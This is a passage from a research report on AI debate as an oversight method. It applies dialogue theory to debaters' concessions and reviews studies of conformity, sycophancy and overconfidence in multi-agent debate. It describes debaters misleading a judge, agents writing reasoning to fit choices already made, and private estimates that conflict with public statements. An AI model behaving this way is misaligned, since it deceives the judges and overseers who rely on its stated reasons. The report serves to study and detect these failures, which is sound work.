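Walton and Macagno consider a shift from one type of dialogue to another legitimate if the new dialogue serves the purpose of the old one or if both parties agree on a new purpose. A shift is illegitimate if one party makes it to get its way while the other is still engaged in the original dialogue. They concede that the six types of dialogue can't settle every case, because the answer also depends on the setting, the speakers' relationship and what they take for granted.

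Theorists disagree about what people may do when persuasion has failed. Some think the two sides may openly agree to look for a compromise, at least when they have to act together, as long as neither mistakes the deal for an answer to the original question. Critics reply that bargaining can't settle whether a claim is true. They add that a speaker who expects a compromise has a reason to open with an exaggerated claim and to stop arguing early. For AI debate the critics seem right, because the judge wants to know the answer and the debaters don't have to act together afterwards.

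Some shifts to another type of dialogue are still useful within an AI debate. The debaters might negotiate over which issue to take first, or pause for a small inquiry in which they run a test and examine the result together. McBurney and Parsons note that nested dialogues need rules about which commitments take priority. A sensible rule would keep the test result when the debate resumes and drop any concessions the debaters made over the agenda. The debaters should also announce the shift to the judge. In a private conversation, only the speakers need to understand the shift, but debaters who understand each other can still mislead the judge they are meant to inform.

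### One dispute with four endings

Suppose that Ana and Ben, the AI debaters from the fire-door example, are arguing about a patch, a small change to a program's code meant to stop it crashing. Ana claims that the patch fixes the crash and doesn't slow the program. Ben claims the opposite on both points. Both accept that the log of the test runs is accurate. Neither has yet mentioned two facts in the log, which is thousands of lines long: the patched program ran 1,000 times without crashing on the file that used to crash it, and each run took 12% longer than before.

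Ana and Ben might reach agreement by reasoned concession. Ben asks why anyone should think the patch fixes the crash, and Ana points to the 1,000 runs. Ben withdraws his denial and concedes. Ana then asks why he thinks the program is slower, Ben points to the timings, and she concedes that too.

Or they might bargain openly. Ana offers to admit that the patch slows the program if Ben admits that it fixes the crash. He agrees and makes his admission, and she makes hers.

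In a tacit trade, each debater concedes a point without having heard a reason for it, and nobody makes an offer. For example, Ben says, "Fine, it fixes the crash," and Ana replies, "Fair enough, it does slow things down."

Finally, they might capitulate. Ben asks why he should believe that the patch fixes the crash, and Ana says again that it does. He asks for evidence, she says that it definitely does, and he gives in. When Ana then asks for evidence of the slowdown, Ben merely repeats his claim until she gives in too.

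In all four versions, the commitment stores go through the same changes:

| Point in the debate | Ana's store | Ben's store |
|---|---|---|
| After the opening claims | log, fixes, ¬slows | log, ¬fixes, slows |
| After Ben concedes | log, fixes, ¬slows | log, fixes, slows |
| After Ana concedes | log, fixes, slows | log, fixes, slows |

The arguments in the reasoned version add nothing to either debater's store because both had already accepted the log. Without that agreement, Ana's argument would have added the 1,000 runs to her store. But that entry would show only that Ana gave an argument at some point, possibly after Ben had already given in. Only the history of moves shows what came before each concession.

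### Four tests for a transcript

The formal rules suggest four tests that an evaluator could apply to a finished debate. The tests are original to this report, and nobody has validated them on real debates.

1. Every concession or retraction follows an argument or an unmet challenge on that very proposition.
2. No concession is conditional on an unrelated one.
3. No challenge is left open.
4. The original dispute is settled.

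The test of grounds, first on the list, comes from the usual replies in Prakken's common form. An argument for a proposition is a ground for the listener to concede it, and a challenge calls for the challenged speaker to give a reason or retract. An unmet challenge is therefore a ground for the challenged speaker to retract, never for the challenger to concede. When Ben capitulates, the unanswered question is his own, so a program that only looked for a nearby challenge would wrongly find that he had grounds to concede.

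This test is stricter than the systems it comes from, most of which let a listener concede a claim before hearing any argument for it. But the test doesn't require anyone to explain a retraction. Peter's "Well, maybe not" passes because Olga had asked him why and he had no answer.

The test of grounds is also weaker than Walton's definition of rational persuasion. For Walton, one speaker rationally persuades another to accept a claim if the other did not already accept it but accepts every premise of the argument for it, and the argument is valid by the standards set at the start. The test requires only that an argument came first, so "You owe me 50,000 dollars since the earth is round" would satisfy it.

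The ban on conditional concessions reflects the six standard moves, none of which is an offer. When a speaker concedes something, the rules add it to the store outright, and they cannot add "the patch fixes the crash, provided that you grant the slowdown". Ana's offer therefore takes the debaters outside a persuasion dialogue. The word "unrelated" is needed because some conditions are reasonable. For example, Ben might agree to accept the fix if Ana can confirm that the test used the same file that crashed for customers, since that bears on whether the patch works.

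The test for open challenges adapts Prakken's in/out rule, under which an unanswered challenge puts a claim out. In his system, the claim comes back in if the challenger surrenders. Here that rule would let the capitulation close the challenge, so the test counts a challenge as closed only when the challenged speaker gives a reason or retracts the claim. In a debate with a fixed number of turns, some challenge will nearly always remain open at the end, so counting the open challenges will be more informative than a pass or fail.

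The outcome rules require debaters to settle the original dispute, which lets an evaluator identify debaters who drift from the question and end up agreeing about something else. If neither side gives in, the evaluator can ask who was ahead on the original claim when the turns ran out.

Applied to the four versions, the tests give these results:

| Test | Reasoned concession | Open bargain | Tacit trade | Capitulation |
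|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concessions have grounds | pass | fail | fail | fail |
| No unrelated conditions | pass | fail | unclear from the transcript | pass |
| No open challenges | pass | pass | pass | fail |
| Original dispute settled | pass | pass | pass | pass |

The unclear entry is a limitation, because Ana may have conceded the slowdown to repay Ben or may have been about to concede it anyway. An evaluator could find out by deleting Ben's concession and rerunning the debate from that point. If Ana then does not concede the slowdown, she was trading. This test is possible with AI systems because their debates can be rerun, unlike conversations between people.

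A debate with no concessions automatically passes the tests of grounds and conditions. Debaters trained to win may well argue that way, so an evaluator also needs to ask whether someone should have conceded. Walton's definition helps answer this because it requires a listener who accepts the premises of a valid argument to accept its conclusion or argue further against it.

### Hard cases

Debaters often grant small points to save time. Suppose Ben remarks that the patch makes the code harder to read, and Ana replies, "True, but the question is whether it works." She has conceded without hearing an argument, so she fails the test of grounds. That seems wrong, because she had never disputed the point and conceding it didn't change who was ahead. The same was true when Olga granted that Paul's car had an airbag. The test should therefore apply only when a concession reverses a position the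 speaker has taken or changes the status of the main claim. Ana could then concede the point about readability without hearing an argument, but not the point about speed, which she had denied.

A debater could exploit that exception by granting a string of trivial points just to look fair-minded to the judge. Walton and Krabbe list influencing onlookers among the side benefits of a persuasion dialogue. A trivial point can also become important later. Ana might lose nothing at first by granting that the tests used only one kind of file, and then find that the whole debate depends on it.

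Narrowing a claim raises a different problem. Suppose Ben finds a line in the log showing that the patched program still crashes on files larger than a gigabyte. Ana, with good reason, withdraws her claim and says instead that the patch fixes the crash for smaller files. Walton holds that the topic of a persuasion dialogue stays fixed, so strictly speaking Ana has lost and started a new dispute. But the judge has learned something more accurate than either opening position. An evaluator should record the loss on the original claim and treat the narrower claim as a new one, without counting the change against Ana.

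A compromise can look very similar. Ana and Ben might settle on the statement that the patch fixes most of the crashes. This also lies between their opening positions, but nothing in the debate supports the word "most". When Ana narrowed her claim honestly, Ben's evidence determined how far she narrowed it. In the compromise, they chose "most" because it fell between their positions.

The tests are weakest against an agent that invents a reason for giving in. Ben might give in because Ana keeps repeating herself, but write that he is now convinced because the patch stops two parts of the program from using the same memory at once. His claim about the patch may even be true, and he passes because the transcript shows an argument followed by a concession. Requiring the argument to come from the other side would catch him, but it would also penalize a debater who worked out the answer independently.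 It would also miss cases where Ana gave an argument but Ben ignored it and gave in to the repetition.

An experiment on multi-agent debate shows why an agent's stated reasons are poor evidence of what changed its answer. In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) had three copies of a model answer a question, read one another's responses and answer again. They also forced agents to choose an answer after reading the responses but before writing any reasoning. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that changed their answers, this forced choice matched the new answer 65.4% of the time, compared with 22.3% when agents reconsidered alone. The corresponding figures were 52.4% and 35.4% for Llama-3.1-8B, and 48.5% and 12.6% for Gemma-4-E4B. Many of the agents that changed their answers seem to have written their reasoning to fit a choice they had already made.

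The agents may have had reasons for giving in, however. They had read their peers' arguments, and Batra and colleagues report that a peer's reasoning influenced them more than its answer alone, although the effects varied by model. An agent might grasp a good argument immediately and explain it afterwards, as people often do. The models were also small, and they were not arguing before a judge.

A better way to find out why an agent conceded is to change what it reads. Batra and colleagues compared the effects of a peer's full message, its answer alone, its reasoning alone and no message. An evaluator could run the same comparison with Ana's argument about the 1,000 runs. If Ben concedes just as readily without it, the argument did not cause his concession.

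### Measuring concessions in AI negotiation

Concessions are easier to measure in price negotiations, because each offer is a number and a concession is a change in that number. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (2026) starts from a standard formula for a broker negotiating a rate with a carrier. Time t runs from 0 to 1, and at time t the broker has moved a fraction t^(1/β) of the way from the lowest rate to the target rate. If β is 1, the broker concedes at a steady rate. Halfway through the talks, a broker with β = 0.5 has covered a quarter of the distance, and one with β = 2 has covered about 71%. If β is fixed in advance, the concessions depend on how much time has passed, not on the carrier's arguments.

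*TERMS-Bench* (2026) tests AI negotiators against a simulated opponent that gives up part of the remaining distance to its walk-away point with each counter-offer. Under the baseline settings it gives up 26% each time, which leaves about 55% of the original distance after two counter-offers and 41% after three. Other settings determine whether the opponent rewards a recent concession or exploits it, so experimenters can control reciprocity, the basis of a tacit trade.

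Shah, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Rationalis?*, measure the timing of concessions. They fit an S-shaped curve to a negotiator's offers and calculate how fast the offers are changing at each moment. One version of their rigidity index uses the length of time, ℓ, during which this speed is at least some fraction of its peak, such as a tenth. If the whole negotiation lasts T, the index is 1 − ℓ/T. Someone who concedes gradually throughout scores near 0, and someone who makes every concession in a short burst scores near 1, regardless of how large the concessions are. A negotiator who holds out for nine-tenths of the talks and then surrenders completely would score about 0.9, so a sudden collapse would count as firmness on this index.

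None of these measures shows why a negotiator moved. *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy* (2026) comes closer by examining each turn, because the final deal can't show whether an agent used its knowledge of the other side strategically or was generally accommodating. A language model reads the agent's private reasoning and extracts what the agent thinks the other side wants. The researchers then check whether the agent's offers move towards those wants and whether they also move towards the agent's own. An agent whose offers move only towards the other side's wants is accommodating its opponent. In debate, this method would depend on the agent's written reasoning, which Batra and colleagues' results give reason to distrust.

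An observer can see trades across several issues when the experimenters set the value of each item. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) studies logrolling, in which each party gives up what it values less to gain what it values more. In one game, two agents divide three books, a hat and two balls. The first agent values each book and each ball at 2 and the hat at 0. The second values the hat at 6, each ball at 2 and the books at 0. If the first takes the books and the second takes the hat, each has given up something worthless to it. In an ordinary debate, nobody has set the values of the points, so an observer can't tell from a single concession whether Ana granted the slowdown because the claim was true or because it mattered little to her.

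*PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) scores negotiators by the total gain they create and how they divide it. In a job negotiation with several issues, pairs of GPT-5 agents averaged 0.960 on a normalized measure of joint gain, compared with 0.874 for pairs of business students. Zhu and colleagues found large differences between models, with some of the strongest ahead of the students, whereas Shah and colleagues had concluded that better models don't negotiate better. AI systems can therefore trade concessions skilfully when asked to, but this doesn't show that they do so when they are supposed to be arguing about facts.

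### Has anyone seen AI debaters bargain?

No published study appears to have directly observed bargaining inside an AI debate or tested whether Walton and Krabbe's classification can reliably separate persuasion from negotiation in one. Robinson and colleagues designed PERSUASIO as a persuasion dialogue in Walton and Krabbe's sense, but its rules award the win for a concession whether or not an argument prompted it. *Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (2026) discusses the dialogue types as background but bases its representation of beliefs on the philosopher Stephen Toulmin's model of argument.

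*The Social Laboratory* (Reza, 2025) used a text-similarity score to measure agreement between two copies of a small Llama model that debated 362 topics, many of them controversial. The similarity of their final stances averaged 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, out of a maximum of 1. Reza interprets this as a natural tendency to seek consensus. However, two statements on the same topic can use similar language and still disagree, and all four versions of the patch debate would score highly. In another experiment, Reza gave a different model a contrarian role and found that the debaters agreed more when the moderator was trying to build consensus. The score does not distinguish whether the moderator drew out better arguments or simply pushed the debaters to agree.

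*What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (2026) likewise compares each agent's opinion before the debate with its opinion at its last turn. *Can AI agents make law?* (2026) focuses more on the process. It has agents with opposing personas draft constitutions, and warns that they may "silently capitulate into consensus". It monitors votes, dissent and how well the personas hold up under disagreement. It also compares clauses drafted from the agents' initial proposals with clauses drafted from the debate. This comparison can show that a clause changed, but an observer would still need the moves in between to know whether an argument or a trade changed it.

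A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could give two debaters several disputed points with known answers, vary the reward for winning each point, and check whether the debaters' concessions depend on the evidence or the rewards. Readers who didn't know the rewards could then try to label each concession from the transcript alone.

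## How often do AI debaters give in without a reason?

Researchers have measured collapse far more often than bargaining, mostly in multi-agent debates about questions with known answers. They usually record each agent's answer before and after it reads what the others wrote, and count the changes. But a changed answer is not necessarily a collapse, because the agent may have read a good argument, or may have been so unsure that it would have answered differently if asked again.

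### Would the agent have changed its answer anyway?

Hao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Flips Are Conformity*, tried to separate these possibilities using five copies of GPT-4o. The copies first independently answered 4,900 questions from MMLU-Pro, a ten-option multiple-choice test, and disagreed on about a fifth of them. For 1,040 of the disputed questions, each copy then reconsidered its original answer under each of three conditions. It worked alone in the self-reflection condition, saw only which options the others had chosen in the answers-only condition, and also saw their explanations in the full-reasoning condition.

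| Condition | Answers changed, disputed questions | Individual accuracy, disputed questions | Majority-vote accuracy, all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | – | 36.88% | 76.22% |
| Self-reflection | 36.98% | 42.17% | 77.35% |
| Answers only | 46.85% | 44.48% | 77.18% |
| Full reasoning | 50.56% | 45.87% | 77.35% |

More than a third of the answers changed under self-reflection, where agents had no other agents to give in to. In the answers-only condition, agents changed their answers 2,436 times. In 55.1% of those cases, the same agent also changed its answer to that question under self-reflection, though not always to the same option. Without the self-reflection condition, a researcher might have attributed all 2,436 changes to peer pressure.

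Hao and colleagues therefore use a narrower measure, strict conformity. An agent conforms if it keeps its answer under self-reflection but switches to a peer's answer when it sees what the peers chose. Agents kept their answer under self-reflection in 3,277 cases, and in 960 of those (29.3%) they switched to a peer's answer in the answers-only condition. This comes close to measuring collapse, because the agents had seen no reasons.

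The estimate is still rough, because a model can answer the same request differently. On GPQA, a graduate-level science test, Hao and colleagues sent GPT-4o three identical requests per question, and 22.4% of the pairs of replies disagreed. So some agents that switched after seeing their peers' answers may have done so by chance. The wording of the request also affects how often a model switches. Given a fixed earlier answer, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider.

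Giving in without a reason is not always a mistake. Of the 960 switches, 349 went from a wrong answer to the right one, 295 from the right answer to a wrong one, and 316 from one wrong answer to another. If several peers independently chose the same option, that is some evidence for it. But copying a peer can't correct an agent when no peer is right, which was true in 49.2% of the cases where an agent started out wrong and kept its answer under self-reflection. When the experimenters chose the four peers' answers, accuracy was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three.

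An evaluator with a record of moves could easily spot strict conformity, because the agent fails the test of grounds by dropping a claim that nobody has challenged and adopting one that nobody has supported. But a change of mind that would have happened anyway can look the same in the record, and the evaluator would have to rerun the agent without its peers to tell the difference. The 349 corrections would also fail the test. That is reasonable if the evaluator wants to know whether the debate gave anyone a reason, but it makes the test a poor guide to whether the new answer is right.

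Concessions that followed an argument were no more reliable. In 487 cases, an agent kept its answer under both self-reflection and the answers-only condition, but switched to a peer's answer after reading the explanations. These concessions would pass the test of grounds, but 30% were corrections and 34% were new errors, compared with 36% and 31% for strict conformity. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because these agents had already resisted their peers' bare answers, but it doesn't support the idea that a preceding argument makes a concession more likely to be right.

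The explanations didn't help the group as a whole either. Compared with self-reflection, they made the majority right on 107 questions and wrong on another 107, and they used 57% more tokens.

### Do bad reasons work as well as good ones?

Hao and colleagues also tested how agents respond to bad arguments. They chose 500 cases in which GPT-4o seemed likely to give in, told the agent that its earlier answer had been the correct option, and showed it a message from one peer supporting a wrong option. The table shows how often each model adopted the wrong answer.

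| Peer's message | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Qwen3-Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| The wrong answer alone | 64.4% | 20.0% | 23.4% |
| The answer and an assertion that it is correct | 64.8% | 23.8% | 37.8% |
| The answer and generic text that doesn't solve the problem | 78.2% | 11.8% | 36.4% |
| The answer and a plausible but wrong explanation | 87.0% | 37.2% | 54.4% |

These rates would overstate how often models give in during ordinary debates, because the researchers chose cases where GPT-4o was susceptible to giving in. Message length alone may also have had an effect. Compared with a bare assertion, the generic text made GPT-4o more likely to give in and DeepSeek-V4-Flash less likely. All three models gave in most often to the plausible wrong explanation.

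The test of grounds would identify an agent that gave in to a bare answer or assertion, but not one that gave in to the generic text, because that text has the form of an argument. A careful reader would see that the generic text doesn't support the answer, but finding the error in the plausible explanation takes knowledge of the subject. In AI debate, the opponent is supposed to find such errors, but in Hao and colleagues' experiment, the agent deciding whether to give in had to find them itself.

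### When the whole group ends up wrong

In *From Debate to Decision*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2026) had three models (Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 32B) discuss MMLU-Pro questions over four rounds. The models initially disagreed on 1,963 of 4,158 test questions. On 469 of those, or 23.9%, they all ended up agreeing on the same wrong answer. The rate ranged from 12.1% in mathematics to 34.8% in law.

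Wang and colleagues blame social reinforcement for the 23.9%, but the figure is better read as an upper limit on how often a correct minority gave in and made a wrong answer unanimous. It also includes disputes in which all three models started with wrong answers, and models that would have switched without reading anything from the others.

The models also had to state a probability for every option, and these probabilities often indicated doubt even when the models all chose the same answer. Wang and colleagues averaged the probabilities and used separate questions to find a cutoff that would keep the correct option about 95% of the time. More than one option remained after the cutoff in 81.9% of the cases where the models agreed on a wrong answer, but in only 31.9% of those where they agreed on the right one. Having more than one option left was a less useful warning in law, where it also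 occurred in 95.9% of the correct agreements, and in mathematics, where it occurred in only 11.4% of the wrong ones.

An ordinary commitment store would lose this information, because it records only that each agent now accepts the answer. Designers could fix this by storing a probability with each commitment. An agent that concedes a claim at 55% has not been persuaded in the same way as one that concedes it at 99%.

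No such fix would help with errors that all the debaters share from the start. By the last round, Wang and colleagues' models had agreed on a wrong answer to 586 questions, including 117 on which they had agreed at the start. Such a debate may contain no challenges or concessions, and would then pass every test based on the record of moves.

Shared errors may be the most common reason AI debates fail. Li, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M3MAD-Bench*, sorted 100 failed multi-agent debates by hand. In 65 of them, the agents had reinforced one another's false assumptions. In another 17, an agent had given the right answer but the method for choosing the group's answer did not select it. The remaining 18 included debates in which a correct agent gave in to a wrong consensus and others that deteriorated into repetition or formatting errors. So fewer than a fifth of the failures involved a correct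 agent giving in, although another reader might have distinguished pressure from shared assumptions differently.

An evaluator could look for reinforced assumptions by counting the claims that nobody challenged. But agents also leave obviously true claims unchallenged, so the count could only suggest where to look. Cases where the group overlooked a right answer are easier to find, because the answer may still be in one agent's commitment store at the end, perhaps with an argument that nobody defeated. Prakken's in/out rule, which uses unanswered attacks to determine who is ahead, would then favour the ignored agent.

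### Following the crowd and losing the thread

Agents in a group can also make one another less accurate. Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, formed ten different groups of three from GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, and compared each group's majority vote before and after two rounds of discussion. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, all ten groups got worse. Across three tests, discussion lowered accuracy in 21 of 30 comparisons. The largest drop was on the general-knowledge test MMLU, where a group of one Llama and two Mistrals fell from 40% to 28%. But a group with one of each model improved on the same test, from 57.8% to 63.4%.

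Wynn and colleagues found that agents switched from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. Hao and colleagues found the reverse, or a tie, in all eight combinations of model and test they tried. The difference may arise because Hao and colleagues used copies of one model, whereas many of Wynn and colleagues' groups included a much weaker model whose wrong answers the other agents could copy. In Wynn and colleagues' groups, an agent was most likely to abandon a right answer when no other agent agreed with it.

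Agents sometimes abandon correct answers without following their peers. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical small models for three rounds. On GSM-Hard, a set of word problems with unusually large numbers, agents running Ministral-3-8B gave up a correct answer 70.0% of the time after reading their peers' work. But the agents adopted the most common answer only 26.5% of the time, and they agreed with one another less than when each revised its work alone. The extra text seems to have confused them.

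Qwen2.5-7B behaved very differently on a set of hard science and logic questions. Its agents adopted the most common answer 85.5% of the time, but gave up a correct answer only 12.9% of the time. A record of commitments can help distinguish these patterns. An agent that follows its peers takes on a claim already in their commitment stores, whereas a confused agent may replace its own claim with one that nobody has made.

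Bertalanič and Fortuna also gave some agents explanations of unrelated problems. On GSM-Hard, the Qwen teams scored 63.2% with these irrelevant explanations, 61.0% when each agent revised alone, and 58.8% with their peers' explanations of the actual problem. The irrelevant explanations may have contained useful examples of arithmetic, but the result still makes it hard to argue that answers improved because of the peers' reasons.

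### How much of this is sycophancy?

Many researchers attribute these results to sycophancy, a tendency to agree with others at the expense of accuracy. *Peacemaker or Troublemaker* (Yao, Shang and colleagues, 2025) tested this with groups of two or three agents running Qwen3-32B and Llama 3.3-70B. Another model, GPT-5-mini, read the debates and scored each agent's sycophancy from 0 to 100. Across the CommonsenseQA experiments, the score correlated strongly with how often agents abandoned correct answers during a disagreement (r = 0.902).

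The correlation is less impressive than it looks because the two measures overlap. The instructions to GPT-5-mini listed changing an answer to match others, without independent reasoning, as a sign of sycophancy. An agent that drops a right answer for a peer's wrong one already fits part of that description. The score also depends on whether the agent reasoned independently, but GPT-5-mini judged this from the agent's written explanation. Batra and colleagues' forced-choice experiment suggests that agents can write explanations to fit choices they have already made.

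Yao and colleagues' "disagreement collapse rate" is the share of disputes with at least one correct agent that don't end with everyone agreeing on the right answer. It reached 86.36% when two copies of Llama debated CommonsenseQA questions. But the rate includes disputes in which the agents continue to disagree, as well as those in which an agent gives in. Two debaters that never changed their answers would score 100%.

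When Yao and colleagues instructed agents to be more or less agreeable, the effects were modest. The accuracy of two Qwen agents ranged from 81.98% to 83.87%, and was lowest when both were "peacemakers". Wynn and colleagues told agents that they would earn a payoff for each correct answer. This didn't significantly reduce the switches from right to wrong answers, and in many cases increased them.

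Simply telling agents to stand firm may not help, because it can prevent helpful changes of answer as well as harmful ones. Hao and colleagues gave agents a prompt that encouraged independence in the fifth of cases where they predicted an agent was most likely to adopt a peer's answer. Harmful switches fell by 1.44 percentage points and helpful ones by 2.12, with no detectable gain in accuracy. A dialogue rule that made concessions harder would have the same problem unless it could distinguish good reasons from bad ones.

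### Retreating to the safest position

Debates about how to invest money can show agents adjusting their positions by degrees, which debates over questions with a single right answer can't. In *Multi-Agent Debate for Explainable Trading* (Huang, Alrassan and colleagues, 2026), agents with different specialities, such as company valuation or market risk, proposed investment portfolios, criticized one another's proposals and revised their own. In debates among four agents over five rounds, the agents first proposed keeping between 10% and 50% of the money in cash. By the end, they all proposed keeping between 55% and 61%.

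Huang and colleagues call this sycophantic convergence. But the agents all ended up with more cash than any of them had first proposed, so they did not settle on a compromise between their proposals. Huang and colleagues also raise another explanation, that cautious positions are easy to defend. A critic can always find something wrong with buying a particular share, but has less to say against holding cash. If each round of criticism pushes the agents towards the position that is hardest to attack, they can converge without sycophancy.

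A dialogue game might not expose this problem and could even encourage it. The agents in these debates had to number their claims, cite evidence and answer each criticism point by point. This would give an evaluator an unusually clear record, but that record might show a proper objection before every concession. Under the in/out rule, the agent holding cash would be ahead if nobody could answer its objections, even if a reasonable investor would accept the risk. However, Huang and colleagues ran this version of the debate on only two market scenarios, and holding so much cash may have been sensible in one or both.

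In a larger experiment with 35 scenarios, if two agents' portfolios became similar too quickly, Huang and colleagues made each agent revise again and limited the change to 10% of its portfolio. This raised the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return relative to risk, by 0.14. Gentler instructions to keep disagreeing had no measurable effect, and the benefit largely disappeared when a third agent joined. The result suggests that slowing concessions can sometimes preserve useful disagreement, although the limit applied whether or not an agent had a good reason to move.

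Some of Huang and colleagues' agents had the opposite problem. In seven of a set of 17 runs that combined Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-5-mini, agents ignored criticism or stopped revising. This is easier to see in a record of moves, because the criticisms remain there as unanswered challenges. In ten runs, the agents' portfolios didn't match their reasoning. An evaluator could detect this by comparing each investment with the claims meant to support it.

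### Debaters who never give way

Opposition can also make debaters more confident. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) assigned ten models to opposite sides of policy questions and ran 60 debates of three speeches each. After every speech, each debater privately bet between 0 and 100 on its chance of winning. Only one side can win, so the two bets should add up to about 100 if both debaters judge their chances well.

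The average bet was 72.9 after the opening speeches and 83.3 after the closing ones. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides' final bets were at least 75. Even when models debated copies of themselves and were told that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, the average rose from 50.0 to 57.1. Some of the increase might come from each debater betting before it saw the opponent's latest speech, but its bet should have allowed for good arguments in that speech too.

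The bets measure confidence in winning, not belief in the assigned side. A debater could expect to win while thinking its position false, as a good defence lawyer might. The format gave debaters no reason to concede, so the experiment doesn't show that they would have refused to accept a decisive argument. But hearing the other side did not make them more cautious about their own performance. Asking them to consider why they might lose limited the increase in confidence to about three points.

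Dialogue games deal with stubbornness better than with most of the other failures. If a debater ignores a challenge, the challenge stays open and counts against the claim, however confident the debater is. A debater that answers every challenge with a weak reason is harder to catch. Tracking commitments alone would not reveal the overconfidence, since two debaters can defend opposite claims without either contradicting itself.

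Prasad and Nguyen also provide a little evidence on whether models present themselves differently in public. In some debates between copies of the same model, both sides could see the bets. The average bet rose from 63.5 to 74.2, almost the same as the rise from 64.1 to 75.2 when bets were private. However, some debaters estimated their chances in private notes, and these estimates conflicted with 20.4% of their public bets and 17.6% of their private ones. So a stated position can differ from the reasoning behind it even when the opponent can't see either.

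### What changes when the sides are fixed

Most of these experiments left agents free to agree, so a figure such as 29.3% for strict conformity does not predict how often debaters trained to win would give in. Prasad and Nguyen's debates are closer to the 2018 design because they had assigned sides and a winner, and they suggest that stubbornness may be the more common problem in that setting. But their models had no special training in debate, and the policy questions had no agreed answers that could be used to check whether a debater should have conceded.

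Forcing agents to disagree doesn't necessarily produce better answers. Li and colleagues tested a method in which one agent has to challenge another. With GPT-4o-mini, it averaged 60.1% on seven text-only tests, compared with 66.2% for a single agent that answered directly and 68.7% for agents that tried to reach a consensus. Forced disagreement did more harm with the weaker Llama-3.1-8B, averaging 38.2% against 51.0% for a single agent.

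Adding a judge doesn't solve the problem, because the judge can also give in without a reason. In some of Yao and colleagues' experiments, a judge chose between the debaters' answers, and judges with higher sycophancy scores more often failed to choose the right one in a dispute (r = 0.639). An evaluator could not detect this from a record of the debaters' moves, since the judge has no commitment store. The evaluator would need to ask the judge which arguments it had relied on, or rerun the decision without them.

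Conformity rates are more directly relevant to debates that let participants agree, such as Elasky and colleagues' design, in which a critic may accept the proposed solution. A critic's agreement is useful only if the critic would have objected to a bad solution. To check this, researchers could ask the critic to reassess the solution without the proposer's explanation, much as Hao and colleagues asked agents to reconsider alone.

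They would have to do this separately for each model. On MMLU-Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers under self-reflection, GPT-4o changed 37.0% and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. If DeepSeek-V4-Flash concedes after an objection, the objection probably contributed, but Qwen3-Plus may well have changed its answer without one.

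## Can a record of commitments show that a debate went well?

An evaluator usually has to rerun Ana to find out why she conceded a point. Other faults can be found in a single transcript by tracking what each debater has claimed, granted and withdrawn. A debater may contradict an earlier claim, ignore a challenge, drop a claim without admitting it, or keep relying on a claim after its only support has gone.

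### Four things to count

Suppose that Ana and Ben argue before a judge about the age of a painting.

| Move | Change to Ana's store |
|---|---|
| 1. Ana claims that the painting dates from before 1750. | + before 1750 |
| 2. Ben asks why. | none |
| 3. Ana answers that it belonged to a duke who died in 1740. | + duke |
| 4. Ben asks why she thinks the duke owned it. | none |
| 5. Ana answers that it appears in the duke's inventory. | + inventory |
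| 6. Ben replies that the painting in the inventory is twice as large. | none |
| 7. Ana withdraws her claim about the inventory. She argues instead that all the paint is original and has cracked with age. | − inventory, + original, + cracked |
| 8. Ben replies that the white paint in the sky contains titanium, which painters first used in the twentieth century. | none |
| 9. Ana answers that a restorer repainted the sky. | + repainted |
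| 10. Ben asks why she thinks so. | none |
| 11. Ana says that the style is typical of the early eighteenth century. | + style |

An evaluator could score a speaker's record of commitments with four simple counts. Here, abandoning a claim means retracting it or asserting something that conflicts with it.

| Count | Definition | Ana's result |
|---|---|---|
| Contradictions | pairs of conflicting propositions in the speaker's store at the end | 1 |
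| Challenges answered | share of challenges after which the speaker gives a reason for the challenged claim or retracts it | 2 of 3 |
| Retractions acknowledged | share of abandoned claims that the speaker openly withdrew | 1 of 2 |
| Dependent claims updated | among claims that have lost every reason the speaker gave for them, the share that the speaker withdrew or supported afresh | 0 of 1 |

Ana contradicted herself by maintaining both that all the paint is original and that a restorer repainted the sky. She never answered Ben's question about the restorer, since her reply was about the painting's style, which has no bearing on whether anyone repainted it. She openly withdrew her claim about the inventory but dropped her claim about the original paint without saying so. She still maintains that the duke owned the painting, although the inventory was her only reason for thinking so.

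Two of the counts overlap, since a claim that someone drops silently stays in the store and produces a contradiction. If Ana had said at move 9 that she no longer thought all the paint was original, she would have had no contradictions and two acknowledged retractions out of two. She would also have lost her argument from the cracks, because cracks show the painting's age only if the paint is original, and under Krabbe's rule withdrawing a premise also withdraws the premises that work together with it. After a comment by the argumentation theorist Chris Reed, Krabbe limited this part of the rule to premises that need each other. Ana's argument from style would survive, because it doesn't need the paint to be original.

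The count of challenges should include only challenges to what a speaker has asserted. Krabbe treats demanding that a speaker defend something they have only conceded as a subtle straw man.

Nobody has validated these counts on real debates, and they don't measure who is winning. Under Prakken's in/out rule, Ana is ahead at the end of this exchange because Ben hasn't answered her argument from style, and the painting may in fact date from 1730. Although a poor record is evidence that something went wrong in a debate, a clean one may only mean that a debater said little. Ben's record is clean, for example, but he claimed very little and Ana never challenged him. An evaluator should therefore report the counts together with how much each debater committed to.

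### The experiments of 2019

Researchers at OpenAI found several of these faults when they tested debate with people in the second half of 2019. *Writeup* (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, 2020) describes debates between two people who understood a physics problem, in front of a judge who didn't. One debater honestly defended the right answer, and the other defended a wrong one by whatever means worked. In one problem, an ice cube with a large air bubble floats in water, and the judge has to decide whether the water level rises, falls or stays the same when the ice melts.

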